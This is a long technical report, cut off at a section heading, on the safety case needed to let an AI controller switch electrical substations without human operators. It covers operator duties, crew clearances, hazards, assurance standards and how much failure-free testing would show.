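# Autonomous AI Control of Electrical Substations and the Safety Case for Removing Human Operators

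## Substations, their operators and what removing the operators would mean

An electrical substation is a site where power lines meet, transformers raise or lower the voltage, and switches connect or disconnect circuits. Electricity usually passes through several substations between the power station and the customer, and the United States had about 55,000 of them in 2022. Substations are typically unoccupied, according to the *Electric Power Generation, Transmission, and Distribution eTool*, a guide from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. Operators watch and switch many sites from a remote office called a control centre. They use SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the system that carries measurements to the control centre and commands back to the substations. Whether an AI system could take over from these operators, with nobody approving or supervising its decisions,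 depends first on what the operators do.

### The equipment

Lines and transformers in a substation connect to busbars, thick metal bars or tubes that act as a common junction. A fault on a busbar therefore threatens everything attached to it. Transformers link busbars at different voltages. Many have a tap changer, a mechanism that adjusts the output voltage in small steps while the transformer stays in service.

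Circuits connect to the busbars through circuit breakers and disconnectors, and most switching rules come from the difference between the two. A circuit breaker can interrupt both ordinary load current and the much larger current of a short circuit. An open disconnector leaves a gap, usually a visible one, which lets a crew see that the supply cannot reach the equipment beyond it. But a disconnector has nothing to put out the arc that forms when contacts part under load, so it must not open while it carries load. The breaker therefore opens before the disconnector when equipment is taken out of service, and closes after it when the equipment is put back. Many substations also have interlocks, which are fixed logic or mechanical locks that block a switching step unless stated conditions hold.

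Earth switches connect dead equipment to the ground. If somebody energises the equipment by mistake, or a neighbouring live line induces a voltage in it, the current can flow to earth without passing through a worker. Closing an earth switch onto live equipment causes a short circuit.

Protective relays detect faults and trip breakers. NERC writes reliability standards for the North American grid, and its *Reliability Fundamentals of System Protection* (2010) describes a protection system as including the relay, the sensors that feed it, the communication links, the station's direct-current supply and the wiring to the breaker's trip coil. If the station's battery is dead, a relay can correctly detect a fault and still fail to trip the breaker. Modern substations often contain dozens of electronic devices with specific protection or control tasks, according to *Substation Virtualization*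 (2026), an article in the trade magazine T&D World.

### Layers of control, from milliseconds to days

Protection acts first on a fault, and too quickly for a person to take part in the decision. When the current and voltage on a line match the pattern of a fault, the relay signals the breaker to open. *Protection* (Rodrick, 2015), a paper for the panel that reviews Britain's Grid Code, gives the time limits. An agreement with a power station may not require a fault to be cleared in less than 80 milliseconds at 400 kV, 100 at 275 kV or 120 at 132 kV and below, counted from the start of the fault until the arc in the breaker dies. If the breaker sticks, the neighbouring breakers have to interrupt the current within another 200 milliseconds.

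A protective relay needs both dependability, the certainty that it will operate when it should, and security, the certainty that it will not operate when it shouldn't. The two trade off against each other, since a more sensitive setting catches more faults but also trips more healthy lines.

After a line trips, automatic reclosing re-energizes it, because lightning often leaves a line undamaged once the arc has gone out. Some schemes wait only long enough for the air around the arc to stop conducting. NERC's *Advantages and Disadvantages of EHV Automatic Reclosing* (2009) describes some extra-high voltage (EHV) lines that reclosed after half a second and others that reclosed after five seconds. A scheme may try once or several times. It may also check whether the line is live or dead, and whether the systems at its two ends are in step.

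Voltage control is slower still. ABB's *Automatic Voltage Regulator Function Block COLTC*, a manufacturer's setting guide, describes a timer that starts when the voltage leaves its permitted band. If the timer runs out, the regulator signals the tap changer to move one step. If one step is not enough, a second, normally shorter delay follows. The *Technical Manual KVGC202*, for another such regulator, gives a range of 0 to 120 seconds for the delay between taps.

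All three of these layers already run on settings that engineers chose in advance, with no human decision at the time. People do still intervene in them. For example, before a crew works on a live line, an operator has reclosing switched off so that the line stays dead if it trips.

The operators' own switching sits above them and takes minutes to hours. Maintenance takes days, and sometimes much longer. One large American grid operator has a special rule for jobs that will last a month or more.

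### What people still do

The *Switching and Clearance Procedure* (2024) of the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that runs much of the high-voltage network in the Pacific Northwest, illustrates how planned switching works. The person who will do the switching first inspects the equipment, then checks which relays and remedial action schemes the job will affect. Remedial action schemes are automatic equipment that takes preplanned wide-area action, such as shedding load, after a defined disturbance. The next step is the switching order, a step-by-step plan on a paper form. For equipment that affects the wider grid, a dispatcher (the agency's name for a control-centre operator) gives permission. After that, nobody may alter the order. The switchman carries it round the site, matches the number on each device against the paper, compares the meter readings before and after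 each breaker operation with what he or she expected, and ticks off the steps in sequence.

One rule that matters a great deal for automation requires all switching to stop if a disconnector is found in an unexpected position or the switchman "has reason to believe any further switching would be improper". Switching cannot resume until the switchman has consulted the dispatcher or substation operator. The rule does not list what counts as a reason.

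Elsewhere the control centre does more of the switching. *Substation Switching Procedures*, from SnoPUD, a public utility in Washington State, gives a worked example of taking a whole substation out of service. The operator opens the breakers over SCADA and watches the current fall to zero. The employee on site helps confirm that the breakers are open and checks a gas indicator on the main high-voltage switch, which the operator then opens remotely. The employee unhooks the switch's motor linkage, locks the switch open and tags it. The thirteen steps alternate strictly between the employee and the operator.

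Operators also have to interpret signals that disagree. To confirm that a breaker has closed, SnoPUD's operators check both its position indication and the load running through it. If a breaker reads as open while current still seems to flow, either the position contact or the current sensor is wrong, and an operator who trusts the wrong one may send a crew towards live equipment. Operators also have to interpret written reports. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), an Idaho National Laboratory white paper, describes how operators at California's grid operator sift by hand through structured data and free-text outage reports, often under time pressure. An AI assistant was on trial there to help with the reading.

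If a fault persists after automatic reclosing, the circuit "locks out", meaning that its equipment stops trying to restore supply, and people decide when to do so. SnoPUD's *Operating Authority* requires a patrol in a storm or emergency to cover the whole circuit, from the source breaker to every open switch at its far ends. The operator may re-energise the circuit once the crew has found no damage, or isolated any it found, and everyone on the patrol has reported in the clear. The operator cannot tell from the sensors that tripped the line whether a fallen conductor is lying across a road.

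Bonneville Power Administration also protects crews at work with a promise it calls a clearance. Many other utilities call the equivalent a work permit, a term Bonneville uses for a weaker permission that gives no protection against electrical contact. The person who issues a clearance assures the holder that disconnectors or similar devices separate the equipment from the grid, that all of those devices are open and tagged, and locked where the design allows it, and that nobody will order them closed until the holder releases the clearance. The holder repeats the details back by voice. To release the clearance, the holder must report that workers are clear, that portable earths are off, and that every switch inside the boundary is in the position in which the crew found it.

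Somebody also still has to go to the site to look at the open gap, test for voltage, fit the earths and repair what broke. Locks matter for this work because they hold whatever the control centre does, but they do not cover everything. At some of the agency's substations, a dispatcher can protect a live-line crew with a remote command that disables reclosing and the breaker's closing circuit. A status change on the dispatcher's screen and indicator lamps at the substation confirm the command. The crew's safety then depends on the control system doing what its indicators show.

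### Three meanings of "removing the operators"

The phrase can mean that nobody is on site. That is ordinary practice, and has been for a long time.

Removing the operators can mean that no person approves individual switching actions. An AI controller is a machine-learning system, such as a language-model agent, that chooses and issues switching or control commands. It would write the switching order and carry it out. A person might still watch, and could stop it.

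Removing operators can also mean that nobody is able to intervene. A utility could do this deliberately by closing the control room. It could also happen through neglect, if the person supervising had hundreds of sites to watch or had lost the skill to switch by hand. Both cases of neglect would look like supervision on paper. Engineers often describe such differences as levels of autonomy, but the labels matter less than whether a particular person could notice a bad command and stop it before it did harm.

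The rest of this report considers the safety of removing human approval and intervention. Field crews would remain in either case. If an AI controller took over the operator's six steps in SnoPUD's procedure, a person would still carry out the other seven and could refuse to continue. The controller would also give the clearance assurances. A wrong clearance decision can kill someone who relied on it, while a wrong decision about a transformer's loading costs money and perhaps interrupts supply.

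Current rules at Bonneville Power Administration also allow any switchman to cut the power on his or her own judgement when life or property is in danger, and tell the dispatcher afterwards. Removing all human intervention would mean either removing this authority or designing an AI controller that can handle a person unexpectedly opening a breaker.

### How an AI controller differs from conventional automation

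Three layers of substation control already run by themselves. The reason to treat a fourth differently is how engineers know what the existing automation will do.

Conventional automation follows fixed rules that a person can inspect. Rodrick gives a good example of what this buys. On some British power stations the backup protection would clear a fault within 800 milliseconds, while the grid company's own backup would typically act within 500. So if both of the station's main protections failed, the wrong breakers would open first. The result would be the loss of a busbar and, in some layouts, of the whole substation. Engineers could find this by comparing two numbers. They could also say what would cure it, which was to change the settings. (The panel first heard of the problem in 2008, and it was still unresolved in 2015, so inspection alone does not get things fixed.)

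Fixed rules can also produce the wrong action when the grid is in conditions their designers did not plan for. During the blackout of 14 August 2003, four lines from the St. Lawrence substation into Ontario tripped together. One, which had no check that its two ends were in step, reclosed across an angle of about 80 degrees and tripped again at once, disturbing the grid further. The other three had such a check, set at 60 degrees, and stayed open. In Ohio that day, a reclosing scheme connected a healthy 345 kV system to a line at only 68 kV. NERC had no record of the logic in use, but judged that 68 kV was probably below the threshold at which the scheme treated a line as dead.

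An AI controller may have no explicit threshold that determines when it acts. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with partners from six other countries, distinguishes machine learning systems as those that learn from data "without being explicitly programmed". Their behaviour depends on a very large set of numerical weights, and no document states in full what they will do in each situation. CISA adds that errors are hard to diagnose when nobody can follow the model's reasoning. Developers also usually build some randomness into language models, so the same alarms could lead to different switching plans on different nights. Whoever runs the system can often reduce that randomness, but the lack of a full specification is a harder problem.

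An AI model's behaviour can also change over time. The model may stay the same while the grid moves away from its training data, which engineers call drift, or the developer may update the model. Conventional protection is also becoming software that utilities can update, and T&D World compares the newest designs to smartphone apps. But an engineer who changes a relay setting can compare the old and new values and work out which faults the change affects. Retraining a neural network can alter its response to situations that nobody meant to touch, and an engineer could learn very little about which ones by comparing the weights before and after.

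The tasks left to operators are largely those for which nobody has managed to write rules. No engineer can list every "reason to believe" that a switching step would be improper. An AI controller that learns from examples is attractive because it does not need such a list, but without one its behaviour is hard to vouch for.

Stewart and colleagues describe a middle ground for utilities: hybrid designs in which a neural network proposes a control action and a physics-based check verifies it. They found that the industry still approached fully autonomous grid optimisation cautiously in 2025, with exceptions such as a system at Entergy Louisiana, a utility, that reportedly prevented 536 outages, partly by rerouting power automatically. That count excludes any outages or unsafe states the system caused, so it is weak evidence about harm. None of this requires the AI controller to replace the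 relays. CISA notes that AI systems may not meet the strict timing of industrial control, and 80 milliseconds is strict. An AI controller would more realistically replace the operators' layer, with conventional protection still running underneath.

### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain has long required them from operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. The argument starts from a claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each. For example, one claim might be that an AI controller will never energise equipment while a crew holds a clearance on it. The argument might be that a separate interlock blocks any such command, and the evidence might be the interlock's design, its test records and an analysis of how it could fail. A reviewer can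 then challenge a particular step, for instance by asking what happens if the interlock's list of clearances is out of date. No substation is perfectly safe now, so somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. A safety case also applies only to its stated setting, so one made for a substation in mild weather does not cover another substation in an ice storm.

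## What the safety case would have to show

A safety case needs a top-level claim specific enough for a reviewer to reject. For substations without operators, the claim might be that an AI controller, with nobody approving or supervising its commands, exposes no worker or member of the public to more than a stated risk of death and interrupts supply no more often than operators do now. The claim would apply only to named substations and within the approved operating envelope.

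The claim names the substations because a safety case covers only its stated setting. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, point out that the American aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and looks at software only as part of a function in a particular aircraft. Similarly, a utility could not buy a model already shown to be safe for substations in general.

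The operating envelope is the set of grid conditions, equipment states and tasks that the approval covers. A cautious first envelope might include planned outages of single transformers and lines, in moderate weather, when every switch reports its position correctly, but exclude restoring supply after a storm. These limits make the safety claim much easier to support, but if the control room has closed, nobody is available to respond to a storm. A narrow envelope therefore only works with operators on call. The case for removing them has to show that the controller also behaves safely when conditions fall outside the envelope.

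### Choosing the risk criterion

One kind of criterion is an absolute limit on dangerous failures. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electrical and programmable safety equipment, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels. At the highest, SIL 4, a function that acts on demand may fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, compare this with the error rates of machine-learning models on common classification tasks, which they put at between one in 10 and one in 1,000. Models have improved since 2022, but the best rate in that range was ten times too high for SIL 4. Showing a rate as low as SIL 4 requires by testing alone also takes a very large number of trials.

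The other kind of criterion requires the AI controller to be no worse than present operation. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC (2024) included one in TR 5469, their joint technical report on AI and functional safety (the part of safety that depends on protective equipment working correctly). It is called *globalement au moins aussi bon*, French for "overall at least as good". Comparing with present operation avoids having to choose an acceptable number of deaths, but it needs a baseline, and operators' error rates are poorly known. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that the human or automated system used as a baseline has often never been certified.

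An overall comparison can also miss important differences. A controller that prevented hundreds of outages but killed one more line worker a year might come out ahead, though the worker's family would not see it that way. Errors could also happen together, because a hundred substations running the same model could make the same mistake on the same night, while a hundred human operators make different mistakes at different times. And people may not accept a controller that is only as safe as human operators. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a judgement that death by autonomous vehicle is 100 times less tolerable than death in an accident caused by a human driver.

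The top claim above uses an absolute limit on harm to people and a comparison for loss of supply, which seems the better arrangement. It probably also needs a separate limit on failures at many sites at once.

Britain also requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means an organisation must keep reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost far more than it is worth. This could be a serious obstacle to removing operators. Even if an AI controller met every numerical limit, a regulator could ask what it would cost to keep one operator watching and how much risk that operator would remove. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports a workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies, including those for workplace, nuclear and rail safety. Those bodies expected developers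 to prove, among other things, that they had weighed several designs under ALARP, and the obvious alternative here would be a design with an operator.

### The sub-claims

The top claim depends first on the engineers having found all the hazards. Aviation suggests that this is the hardest part. Bloomfield and Rushby know of no accident to a modern aircraft in which the fault lay in checking the system against its safety requirements. The requirements themselves were at fault. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with the hazard that one faulty sensor could make an automatic system push the nose down. An AI controller could likewise obey every rule its designers wrote and still kill someone because a rule was missing.

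*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) argues that in complex surroundings engineers can realistically find hazards only scenario by scenario, and must then justify that they have considered enough scenarios. It contrasts self-driving cars with London's Docklands Light Railway, which has a good safety record without drivers, partly because barriers keep people off the track. The inside of a substation is like the railway, with a limited number of switches in known places, but the grid outside and the crews who enter are more like the road.

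The case must also show that the controller's commands are safe within the envelope. McDermid and colleagues separate errors caused by a wrong picture of the world from bad decisions made with a perfect one. A controller might register a breaker as open because a contact has stuck, or it might have every position right and still open the wrong transformer's breaker. Better sensors help only with the first kind of error. For bad decisions, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a separately assured guard wherever a result is hard to construct but easy to check. Some switching rules fit that description well, such as the rule against opening a disconnector under load, but Bonneville's rule about stopping on any "reason to believe" that a step is improper does not fit it at all.

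Next, the controller or another system must recognise when conditions have left the envelope. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British professional network, set an objective that autonomous systems tolerate inputs unlike those in training. According to ISO/IEC, simple limits on each measurement are unlikely to be enough. Every current and voltage at a substation could be within its usual range while the combination was new, for example when rooftop solar pushes power backwards through one transformer and the other is out for repair. Recognising the change would not be enough, because this controller could not hand control to a person as most autonomous systems can.

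A further sub-claim is that runtime monitors and fallback controllers detect and contain the controller's failures. The case has to show that one fault cannot disable both the AI model and these safeguards. The British regulators at the workshop wanted tests showing that the AI and the safety systems were independent.

The safety case needs a separate sub-claim for protecting crews and the public, because they depend on the information the controller reports as well as on the commands it issues. A controller that never issued a bad command could still report to a crew that a line was dead when a second supply was feeding it.

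Finally, the safety case has to remain valid through model updates, attacks and loss of communications. Lee and colleagues note that many AI applications run on models that another company maintains and may change without the owner's control, so the owner cannot freeze the version that was assessed. A utility could insist on running a fixed copy on its own computers, but it would have to decide what to do if the developer found a flaw in that copy, since a corrected version would be a different model and need new evidence. An intruder could also feed the controller false but plausible measurements. If the link to a substation drops halfway through a job, the case must specify what state the equipment waits in and for how long.

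### The hazards

Most of the hazards fall into five groups. Relays and other protection keep running underneath the AI controller, so for each group it is useful to ask why that protection might not be enough.

| At risk | What the AI controller might do | Why existing protection may not prevent harm |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Energise equipment while a crew is working on it, or tell a crew that live equipment is dead | A relay trips only after current has begun to flow, which may be too late |
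| The public | Restore a line that has fallen across a road | A wire lying on dry ground may draw too little current for a relay to detect |
| Equipment | Leave a transformer overloaded, or open a disconnector under load | A relay may limit the damage by tripping a busbar or transformer, which cuts supply |
| Supply | Open the breaker of the only transformer in service, or fail to restore a hospital | Relays respond to faults, and an unwise command to a healthy breaker is not a fault |
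| The wider grid | Take out a line when its neighbours are near their limits, disable a remedial action scheme, or repeat one mistake at many sites | Relays save each overloaded line by disconnecting it, which pushes more power onto the rest |

Several of these are failures to act, or to act in time. A test that only counted bad commands would miss them.

### Why there is no single safe state

In many industries the equipment can simply stop. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) presents an AI system that forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread while a ship takes on fuel. If the concentration becomes dangerous, an independent emergency shutdown closes the valves and stops the pumps, whatever the forecast. The shutdown is expensive and disruptive, but it brings the hazard under control.

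Switching off a substation removes the hazard of electric shock but creates others. Home ventilators, traffic signals and water pumps lose power. The power that had been passing through the substation takes other routes and may overload them. The substation's own batteries, which supply the relays and trip the breakers, run down after some hours without charging. Restoring supply is also difficult, because heaters and refrigerators that have been off for hours all start at once. Adler and Klaes make the general point that a shutdown can itself be dangerous in some situations.

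Doing nothing is not always safe either. An overloaded transformer keeps heating up. A fallen line that the relays have missed stays live until someone switches it off. If the controller stops halfway through a switching sequence, it may leave the supply dependent on one transformer as a storm approaches.

ISO/IEC, following IEC 61508, define a safety function as one that achieves or maintains a safe state "in respect of a specific hazardous event". The safe state for a crew working on a transformer is disconnected, locked and earthed, while for a hospital on the same substation it is energised. A safety case therefore has to name a safe state for each hazard and each stage of a job, and to say how long it stays safe and what brings it about. It also has to settle conflicts in advance, presumably in favour of the person who could touch a conductor. ISO/IEC add that the problem must be detected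 while the safe state can still be reached. For a hot transformer, this means acting while there is still somewhere else to move the load.

### Taking a transformer out of service

Suppose a substation has two transformers, T1 and T2, which share a load of 34 MVA (megavolt-amperes, the usual unit for transformer loading). Each can carry 40 MVA. A crew needs to work on T1 from this afternoon until noon tomorrow.

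The controller first has to check that T2 can carry the load alone. T2 can carry the present load, but if the load will reach 43 MVA at seven this evening, T2 will be overloaded, and if it trips there will be no transformer left. The safety case would have to show that T2 can carry the highest load expected during the whole outage, and that the utility can restore supply within a stated time if T2 fails. The evidence would be a comparison of past forecasts with actual loads, an up-to-date rating for T2 (a broken cooling fan may have lowered it), and a power-flow calculation by conventional software that does not rely on the AI model.

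T1's breakers open next, normally on the low-voltage side first, so that T2 picks up the load and the high-voltage breaker has little current to interrupt. The controller could open T2's breaker by mistake and black out the substation, or a breaker could open on only two of its three phases. The safety case must show that only T1's breakers receive the command and that every phase opens. An interlock could block the disconnection of either transformer unless the other is connected and carrying load, and engineers can test that interlock exhaustively. They should also test what happens when someone has swapped two labels in the SCADA database, because the AI model and the interlock may then both be using the same wrong data.

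The safety case would have to show that no disconnector moves until the breaker is open on all phases, and that each disconnector then leaves a full gap. If a breaker phase has stuck closed, an opening disconnector will draw an arc that can burn anyone nearby and short-circuit the busbar. Interlock tests with deliberately false breaker signals would support the first claim. The second requires a person or a camera to check the gap. If an AI model interprets the camera image, the safety case also needs evidence that the model is reliable.

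A less obvious hazard here is that a transformer works in both directions, so a small low-voltage supply left connected on one side can put a lethal voltage on the other. The claim has to cover every source that could feed T1, including any temporary one missing from the drawings. It depends on records and is only as reliable as the last inspection.

The worker proves the equipment dead by testing each conductor with a voltage detector, and checks the detector on a known source before and afterwards. The hazard is that the equipment is still live, or that the worker is at the wrong transformer, T2. The claim is that nobody earths or touches a conductor until a test at that spot has shown it to be dead. None of the controller's own measurements can replace this test. The controller must wait for the worker's report, and stop if the report is wrong or incomplete. The evidence must therefore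 include trials with reports such as "dead on two phases", reports about the wrong transformer, and reports cut off in mid-sentence.

The next hazards the safety case would have to address are an earth switch that closes onto live equipment and an earth that nobody fitted. An interlock can hold the earth switch open until the disconnectors are open, and tests can show that it does. Portable earths are harder to verify because SCADA usually has no sensor on them, so the evidence is a register that the crew fills in and a count of the earths at the end of the job.

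The controller then issues the permit, the promise that Bonneville calls a clearance. The hazard is that the boundary has a gap, or that someone else, such as another controller or an engineer restoring supply during an emergency, breaks the promise. The claim is that every device on the boundary is open and locked and will remain so. The evidence would include a comparison of the boundary with the equipment on site, a record of the crew leader reading back the details, and tests of a separate block in the control system that the AI controller cannot lift by itself.

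The steps are then reversed, and the worst accident becomes possible. The crew removes and counts its earths, the leader gives back the permit, the earth switches open, the disconnectors close, and the breakers close last, starting with the high-voltage side. The controller could energise T1 with an earth still fitted, or after a worker has gone back for a spanner. It could also return T1 to service with its relays still switched off from testing, or with its tap changer so far from T2's position that current circulates between the two transformers. The safety case would have to show that no disconnector closes until the permit is back, every earth is accounted for and the protection is working. The evidence has to come from the permit record, the register of earths, the relay status and a person's report that the site is clear.

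Simple devices and people can provide most of the protection at the steps most likely to kill someone. An interlock, a padlock and a voltage detector work the same way however the AI controller reached its decision. It is harder to delegate to such devices the load forecast, the boundary of the permit, or the interpretation of what a tired person says on the radio.

### How engineers write and attack the argument

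Safety engineers often draw such an argument as a tree. In goal structuring notation, each claim is a goal, a strategy explains how a goal divides into smaller ones, and circles at the bottom hold the evidence, called solutions. Other symbols hold the context. For the permit, the goal might be that nobody can energise T1 while the permit is in force, and the strategy might be to consider every path by which T1 could become live. Each path then has its own goal, supported by a test report or inspection record, and the context is a particular version of the substation's drawing. Another common scheme, claims–arguments–evidence, has much the same structure.

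The permit argument fails if the list of paths is incomplete, so the safety case needs a separate claim that the list is complete. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a side-claim. In their method, Assurance 2.0, the sub-claims at each step should normally guarantee the claim above them, and a step where they don't counts as a gap.

The method also gives reviewers a formal way to object, called a defeater. A defeater is a doubt about one part of the argument, written into the case as a claim, such as "A contractor has connected a temporary supply that is not on the drawing." The team has to refute it with evidence or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Refuted defeaters stay on file so that a later reviewer with the same doubt can see how the team answered it.

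If the controller issued no dangerous command in 10,000 simulated jobs, the safety case would still have to explain why the simulation resembles the substation closely enough to conclude that the controller will issue none there. Reviewers should also ask whether an unsafe controller would have produced the same result. If all 10,000 jobs were routine, it might well have.

Confidence in a safety claim is a separate judgement from the claim itself. A team might claim that the controller fails dangerously once in 100,000 jobs and be 95% confident of this, which Bloomfield and Rushby interpret as an expectation of being wrong one time in twenty. Suppose the true rate is one in 100 if the team is wrong. The expected rate is then about one in 2,000, fifty times worse than the claim, and nearly all of it comes from the 5% chance that the team is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby write that critical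 systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday ones. They think random testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) provide very little of it.

The most serious criticism of safety cases is that they invite confirmation bias. A team that sets out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will usually find some. The standard example is the Royal Air Force's Nimrod. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, and the official review found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. Utilities could easily make the same mistake, since substations have also run for decades and most switching is uneventful.

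Bloomfield and Rushby largely accept the criticism. They designed defeaters to counter complacency and confirmation bias, which they consider the main hazards of assurance. They also recommend counter-cases, in which somebody argues that the system is unsafe, and having the team try to refute the claim of danger instead of confirming the claim of safety. These measures help, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider an argument finished when nobody can conceive of new information that would change the verdict, and a team with little imagination can reach that point early. Defeaters are most useful when line crews, operators and hostile outsiders write them and the project manager cannot delete them.

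### What the standards ask of learned components

No published standard sets out how a utility should make this case for an AI controller in a substation, and the nearest is IEC 61508. Engineers using it identify the hazards, assign a safety integrity level to each safety function, and choose development measures from tables for that level. Adler and Klaes explain that these tables do not carry over to machine learning because the tables describe steps in writing conventional software, and training a model involves different steps. Engineers also cannot simply show that a new measure works as well as an old one, because the standard never specifies how effective the software measures have to be. Its numerical targets apply only to random hardware faults, and it treats every software fault as systematic, meaning built in during development.

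The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 is still the published one. Voting on the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and a catalogue still listed it as in development that month. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the likely publication date. The changes listed for the software part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), include new requirements on regression testing, which means repeating old tests after a change. These would suit a model that receives updates, but machine learning is not on the list. The guidance on "data driven systems" concerns conventional software that engineers configure with data. The series also leaves most requirements on malicious attack to other standards. According to IEC, a revision to Part 1 sets levels of independence for safety assessors, which is directly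 relevant to the concern about confirmation bias.

TR 5469, which is more directly about AI, sorts uses of AI by how directly they can affect a safety function. The levels run from A1, where an AI model can make the safety system's decisions automatically, to D, where the model is separated well enough that it cannot affect the safety function. The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I with existing standards, while Class II needs additional methods. No known set of methods would reduce the risk of Class III enough, and it can be used only at level D.

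An AI controller that chooses switching commands changes how often relays and interlocks have to act, which ISO/IEC give as an example of level C. A utility would therefore struggle to justify level D by pointing to those safeguards. Flehmig and colleagues placed their hydrogen forecaster at level D, with human operators reading its output and a conventional shutdown system beneath it. When a crew relies on the controller's assurance that T1 is isolated, the controller is arguably performing a safety function, which would be level A1. The level could decide the whole case for a large neural network, which would probably be Class II or III. Level C or A1 would also rule out learning during operation, since the ISO/IEC report's example scheme allows that only at level D. Conventional locks and logic should therefore replace the AI model in providing the permit assurance as far as possible.

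ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (January 2024), gives guidance only. A British catalogue still lists it as current. According to BSI, the British standards body, a joint group of AI and functional-safety experts is preparing its successor, the TS 22440 series. Part 1 will contain requirements, as DIN's *Artificial intelligence* project page for the German version shows, and Part 3 will give examples. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, and in October Flehmig and colleagues still described the series as a committee draft.

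UL 4600, an American standard, comes closer because it requires a safety case for products that operate without human supervision. The third and most recent edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers vehicles. The standard's hazard prompts began as lists for cars and vans, and the first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), made no particular attempt to cover other uses. On learned components, UL's *Intent and key principles* mentions the reliability of the hardware and software that machine learning needs, and leaves specialised applications to later standards. A utility could borrow the structure but would have to replace the prompts about roads with prompts about earths and permits.

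The University of York's two methods are also guidance, and they give the most detail on how to do the work. SACE covers an autonomous system as a whole. Its eight phases run from defining the operating context and hazardous scenarios to verification, and each produces part of the safety argument. One phase covers operation outside the approved domain where handing control to a person would be impracticable or unethical, as it would be at a substation with no operators. AMLAS covers the system's learned component. It starts by defining the component's role and safety requirements, then calls for evidence about the training data, the training and the testing of the model. The data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. That would be difficult for switching because almost all of a utility's records are of jobs that went well, so a model trained on them would have very few examples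 of situations in which an operator should refuse.

Other British bodies have reached similar conclusions. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the IET, the engineers' professional institution, describes a gap between how AI is built and the practices safety standards recommend, and looks to alternative safety arguments to fill it. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a report for the nuclear regulator, ONR, found the regulator's safety principles sound but suggested that the guidance beneath them would need reinterpreting.

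At the workshop that Abeywickrama and colleagues describe, the evidence that regulatory and assurance bodies wanted for autonomous robots included a guarantee that human operators could intervene when needed. A safety case for removing operators cannot offer that guarantee, which is a harder problem than missing guidance. It would have to persuade a regulator to drop the requirement or show that something else does the same job.

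## What testing and mathematical proof can establish

A utility that wanted a regulator to accept substations without operators would probably start with its record of hours under AI control without a dangerous failure. Statistical methods can use this record to estimate an upper limit on the failure rate, though the limit is usually higher than people expect. Mathematical proof can cover cases that no test has reached, but only within a model of the equipment, which may be wrong.

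### How much a clean record shows

Suppose the AI controller fails dangerously at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without a dangerous failure is then e^(−λn). Setting this chance to 5% gives λ = ln 20 / n, or about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one n-hour trial in twenty would pass without a dangerous failure, so engineers who observe such a trial can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 3/n. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

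Showing that dangerous failures occur at a rate below 10⁻⁷ an hour, or one in 10 million hours, takes about 30 million hours without one. That is about 3,400 substation-years. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁸ takes ten times as long.

These rates correspond to safety integrity levels in IEC 61508. The standard's numerical targets do not cover software faults, so they serve only as a scale for an AI controller. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives the failure-free hours needed to just meet each level for a function in continuous use. The last two columns convert these hours for substations.

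| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, below | Clean hours needed (95% confidence) | Substation-years | Time for 500 substations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁵ | 34 | 25 days |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁶ | 340 | 8 months |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ | 3,400 | 7 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁸ | 34,000 | 68 years |

Each safety integrity level (SIL) covers a tenfold range of failure rates, and the IEC (2000) guidance on using operating experience sets the target at the lowest rate in the range instead of the highest. This makes every required operating time ten times longer, so 500 substations would need 68 years to demonstrate SIL 3.

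A controller that mostly waits can accumulate hours without doing anything difficult, so it is fairer to count switching sequences. Suppose 500 substations each carry out 100 sequences a year. After a year with no dangerous errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 3 divided by 50,000, or 6 × 10⁻⁵ per sequence. At that rate, the fleet would average three dangerous errors a year. The figure does not support a SIL 4 claim, although it lies within the SIL 4 band for functions that act on demand. That band is for functions needed no more than about once a year, such as an emergency shutdown. Expressed per hour, the limit is about 7 × 10⁻⁷, which is in the SIL 2 band.

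The average can also hide a higher error rate on unusual jobs. If 500 of the 50,000 sequences involved a temporary supply, finding no dangerous errors in those 500 supports an upper limit no lower than 3/500 for such jobs, or one dangerous error in about 170.

### Whether more testing would help

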